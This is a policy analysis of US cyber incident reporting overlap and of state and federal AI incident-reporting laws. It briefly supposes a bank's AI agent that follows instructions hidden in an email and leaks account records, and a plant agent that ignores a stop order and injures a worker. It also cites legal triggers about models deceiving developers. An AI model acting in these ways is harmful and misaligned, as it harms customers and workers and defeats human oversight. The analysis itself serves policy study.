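GAO also counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, containing at least 125 reporting requirements: 48 for incidents, 52 for security plans and other technical information, and 25 for audits and similar reviews. More than 60 percent of the reporting requirements do not concern incidents, so even a perfect fix for incident reporting would leave them in place. GAO called requirements "potentially duplicative" when they were of the same type, without comparing the questions that agencies ask, so its count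 can help locate possible duplication but does not measure how much exists.

### What companies told GAO

GAO also held three panels with industry representatives. At the first, which it reported on in July 2025, one participant said "we are no closer today than we were 10 years ago." Another said that up to seven auditors could ask an organization in their sector for the same information, according to MeriTalk's *GAO industry call for unified cyber rules across critical sectors*. The second panel met in September 2025 with seven representatives from different sectors. GAO reported in March 2026 that they thought the expected incident reporting rule could help streamline other regulations, a more favorable view of CIRCIA than commenters had expressed in their 2024 letters.

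The third panel met for three hours in July 2026, and GAO published its report on September 28. Ampyx Cyber describes six participants, two each from energy, finance and health care. Most of them, which in GAO's usage means at least four, said that either the CIRCIA proposal or the SEC's disclosure rules conflicted with their own sector's requirements. Because GAO chose the participants from organizations that had already commented on the CIRCIA draft or answered ONCD's request, the panel adds detail to known complaints but does not independently confirm them.

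A few finance participants described reporting one incident to the National Credit Union Administration within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and under SEC rules within four business days. Few institutions, if any, would owe all three reports, because credit unions belong to their members and have no publicly traded shares. The deadlines also do not conflict, since a company that meets the shortest one has met them all. The different definitions of a reportable incident are a stronger objection, because a company must decide separately under each one whether to report.

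The energy participants named eight regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting. But Ampyx Cyber points out that only two of the 19 regulations GAO lists under energy require incident reports. Most of an energy company's overlapping duties therefore come from rules written for other sectors or for all sectors. One of the two, a standard for the electric grid, produced 16 reports in its first four years. An average of four reports a year across the industry is little paperwork, though companies still have to train staff and decide whether each event must be reported.

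### Whether the CIRCIA rule can align the others

The administration now presents the CIRCIA rule as part of the solution. In March 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to make sure "that incident reporting makes sense to industry," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). By late September, he was saying that the rule would harmonize incident reporting, Federal News Network reported.

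Former Senator Rob Portman, one of CIRCIA's sponsors, has said that lawmakers meant the law to be the main way for companies to report cyber incidents to the federal government, according to the law firm Wiley's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*. But CIRCIA's "substantially similar" exception excuses companies only from reporting to CISA, so Cairncross's promise depends heavily on agencies that CISA does not control.

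Leiserson's argument about banks and water plants applies less well to incident reports. Both may need the same login protection, but Healey argues that governments must first decide what each report is for, and that this purpose should determine its deadline and questions. The purpose can differ even between two reports from the same bank.

By contrast, Pearl (2026) argues in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that AI-driven compliance has made fixing inefficient cyber rules less important than ever. Software that fills in several forms from one set of facts would remove much of the clerical work. But the company would still be legally responsible for every filing and would still send sensitive details to several agencies.

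Healey is right about deadlines and detailed questions, but agencies can share some things before they settle every purpose. In one small example, electric utilities may use the Department of Energy's form for both the grid standard and the department's emergency reporting rule, according to Ampyx Cyber, even though the two require different information and have different thresholds.

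## The industry case against a separate layer of AI incident reports

While federal agencies were trying to align their cyber rules, three states created new reporting duties for AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Trade groups argue that duties like these could make companies repeat reports they already file about cyberattacks. The amount of overlap depends on which events the AI laws cover, and so far they cover very few.

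### What the state laws require

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duty. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of these:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
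- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

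The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same four triggers as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois terms below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the act the governor signed on July 6, 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
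|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Can a federal report satisfy it? | Yes, if the state designates the federal rule | Yes, on the same condition, but New York must get a copy | Yes, if the state designates the rule and it also requires independent audits |

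If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The ordinary report is short and requires far less information than CISA's proposed form. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

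A CISA report probably could not replace any of these. California's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, accepts only federal rules that set equivalent or stricter requirements for critical safety incidents and are intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois set similar conditions. CIRCIA is about cyberattacks and would not easily meet these conditions.

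### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about stolen model weights, credible attempts to steal them, a model's efforts to escape oversight, dangerous capabilities and some near misses. Developers would have to report these events even if they caused no harm. GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, introduced on June 25.

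The bill directs the Secretary to minimize duplication, but it does not override state reporting duties or excuse anyone from reporting to CISA. California could plausibly accept the federal report, since the bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than the state's 15 days. New York would have trouble calling seven days equivalent to its 72 hours, and Illinois would have to refuse because the bill requires no audits. A developer could therefore have to file an additional report.

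The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the four state triggers but drops the death-or-injury requirement for two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, gives the deadline as 72 hours. The sponsors want a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let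 the federal government block unsafe models.

### What industry objects to

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, has made the case against separate AI reports more fully than any other trade group. *BSA Raises Concerns Over AI Incident Reporting Language in Draft Guidance* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes its comments to NIST, the federal standards agency. BSA asked who would know about an incident, how to define one and establish its cause, where to report it, and how the reports would overlap with those on cybersecurity, privacy and critical infrastructure.

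The complaint about definitions had merit in 2024, when California legislators were considering SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have made developers report a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", and CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, pointed out that it never defined "unsafe". SB 53 has no such trigger. The Business Software Alliance's own *BSA Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32* (2026) now cites California's thresholds as "highly specific" and urges South Korea to be equally precise. The remaining gap is that none of the three state texts defines loss of control.

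The problem of causation is harder to dismiss. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and someone uses the copy to hurt people in October. The developer must report the theft only if the theft resulted in the injuries, and the developer may have no way to find that out. Both House bills would solve this by requiring a report on the theft itself.

BSA's Korean filing also argues that a developer may not hear about an incident in a customer's product unless the customer reports it, and should not be liable for missing what it could not reasonably have known. The state laws already start the time limit only when the developer discovers the incident or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. CalChamber's worry that developers would have to monitor every downstream use of an open model is also weaker under SB 53, because the law's reporting section contains no duty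 to monitor. Since customers often learn of an incident first but have no duty to tell anyone, BSA's point is a better argument for giving them some responsibility than for dropping reports.

The evidence for a patchwork is mixed. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the New York law another unique state standard, partly because of its 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model, with closely matched definitions and thresholds. The common model is the better description of incident reporting, because a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline and could send nearly the same report to every recipient. New York's deadline also matches CIRCIA's, so extending it to 15 days would align the states with each other but not with the federal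 cyber rule. The patchwork could still get worse, because New York's new office may add reporting requirements.

### How much of the opposition concerns duplication

Overlap with cyber reports is a minor point in the industry filings. Of eight filings from 2024 to 2026, only four raise it, all by BSA, and usually in a clause or a sentence. BSA makes the argument at most length in its Korean filing, where it says that many AI safety incidents already fall under companies' cyber response programs and that a second process would add work without making anyone safer.

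The other four filings raise different objections. In August 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto of SB 1047, arguing that the bill was premature, would duplicate federal efforts on AI and would hurt open-source models, but its letter did not mention incident reports. CalChamber objected to them as vague and unworkable, though most of its criticism concerned liability and penalties. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, which BSA also signed, objected to audits, reviews before release and liability for other people's misuse in an early version of the RAISE Act, but did not mention incident reports.

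The fourth concerns regular reports, which companies file whether or not anything has gone wrong. In October 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) commented on a Commerce Department proposal for quarterly reports on advanced models and computing clusters. The department had estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, which is 333 hours each if all 15 report, or about 83 hours per quarterly report. The Chamber said its members thought this estimate was too low, but it gave no figure of its own and asked for annual reports instead. This objection is relevant to the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send the three states, by default every three months, but it has little to do with a short report on a rare disaster.

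BSA has since moved toward accepting some incident reporting. In its July 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Business Software Alliance (2026) said that any reporting duty for frontier models should be narrow, direct reports to a single national body, allow enough time to file them and avoid overlap with cyber reports. It gave the unauthorized modification or theft of model weights as an example of a suitable trigger.

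### Three incidents

The overlap claim is easiest to judge on particular cases. The companies in these cases are assumed to be covered entities under the 2024 CIRCIA draft, as a large AI developer almost certainly would be. The third case has two versions because the state laws treat the two very differently.

| Incident | CISA, under the CIRCIA draft | State AI offices | Commerce, under the House bills |
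|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders steal model weights | Yes | Only if death or injury results | Yes |
| An attacker tricks a bank's AI agent into leaking customer data | Probably, from the bank | No | Probably not |
| An agent escapes control and injures a worker, with no intrusion | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A model recommends fatal drug doses, with no intrusion | No | No | Probably not |

Theft of the weights is a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the developer would have to report it to CISA within 72 hours. The developer would not have to report it to the states unless it led to a death or injury. In that case, the developer might have to report to CISA and all three states, and no state could easily accept the CISA report in place of its own.

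Under both the House bills and BSA's suggested trigger, every such theft would require reports to CISA and Commerce. BSA asks Congress to avoid overlap, yet its example of what a narrow AI duty should cover is the AI incident that overlaps most with cyber reporting. CIRCIA's "substantially similar" exception might not help under H.R. 9477, because the bill's seven-day deadline is not similar to CIRCIA's 72-hour one. It would be more practical for Commerce to accept a copy of the CISA report and ask only what the stolen model can do.

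In the second case, an attacker hides instructions in an email to a bank. The bank's customer service agent, a program built on a frontier model, follows them and sends out thousands of account records. Under CISA's draft, reporting depends more on an incident's effect than on the technique, so the bank would probably have to report if the loss was substantial. It would also owe the usual privacy notices. The state AI laws would not apply, since nobody was hurt and the model was not deceiving its developer. The bank's cyber and privacy reports would overlap, but that kind of duplication is familiar. The model's developer, which may be the only company able to fix the weakness, might never hear about it.

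For the third case, suppose an agent running equipment at a chemical plant ignores an order to stop and injures a worker. The developer would have to report a loss of control to the states once it learned of the injury. CISA would probably receive no report, because the plant gave the agent its access and nobody broke in. This is not certain, because a lawyer could argue that an agent acting against orders has no authority to be in the system, and the draft does cover serious effects on the safety of operations. But it would be odd to rely on a cyberattack rule to get such an incident reported.

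Suppose a hospital's model recommends the wrong drug doses and two patients die. Nobody lost control of the model, and it did none of the three things that make a risk catastrophic, so nobody would have to report the deaths to CISA or the state AI offices. The state laws cover only a small part of what cyber reporting misses, so they are less of a burden than industry fears and also less useful than their supporters might hope.

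### The case for reporting more

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes a broader system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could submit their own reports. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases, as accident investigators do in transportation. CSET argues that no single kind of reporting is enough. In health care, for instance, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

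CSET agrees with industry that fragmented reporting rules are a problem. It warns that relying on state initiatives or rules for single domains will probably produce inconsistent data. It wants one federal framework that collects a standard set of facts and leaves room for each field's needs. This closely resembles the Cyber Incident Reporting Council's recommendation for cyber incidents, a common form with added modules. A reader could therefore accept industry's whole complaint about scattered duties and still want more AI reporting.

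Developers might gain from AI incident reporting too. Sean McGregor, who launched the open-source AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, the public will blame careful companies for the harm that careless ones cause. People trust aviation, he says, because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile.

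The state laws will not produce statistics like that. California must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but the laws require reports only of incidents so severe that the totals may often be zero. The reports also don't measure how much people use the models, so there is no equivalent of miles flown. McGregor's argument depends on many reports of lesser failures. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, suggests making reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary and requiring reports only for grave events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bill that would create a voluntary program for AI flaws at NIST, in consultation with CISA.

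Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements could produce a lot of information of little use, and that reports could invite lawsuits. Jeanmarie replied that a company that takes part and learns from others' incidents has evidence that it acted reasonably. That would help a company that fixed the problem much more than one that reported a flaw and left it in place. H.R. 9477 would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. California's reporting section and New York's act keep reports out of public-records requests but don't bar their use as evidence, so companies have more reason to worry about lawsuits over state reports than over the proposed federal ones.

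### The European comparison

The overlap complaint has more force in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems within 15 days, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, as BSA's Korean filing notes. A cyberattack could easily cause such a disruption and trigger cyber reports as well. In Business Software Alliance's *EU* (2025), a November statement, the group asked policymakers not to require duplicate reports under the AI Act and cyber laws. Later that month, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, a portal for sending one report to several authorities. The proposal covered reports under cybersecurity, data protection and related laws but left out the AI Act's serious incidents, which companies would still have to report separately.
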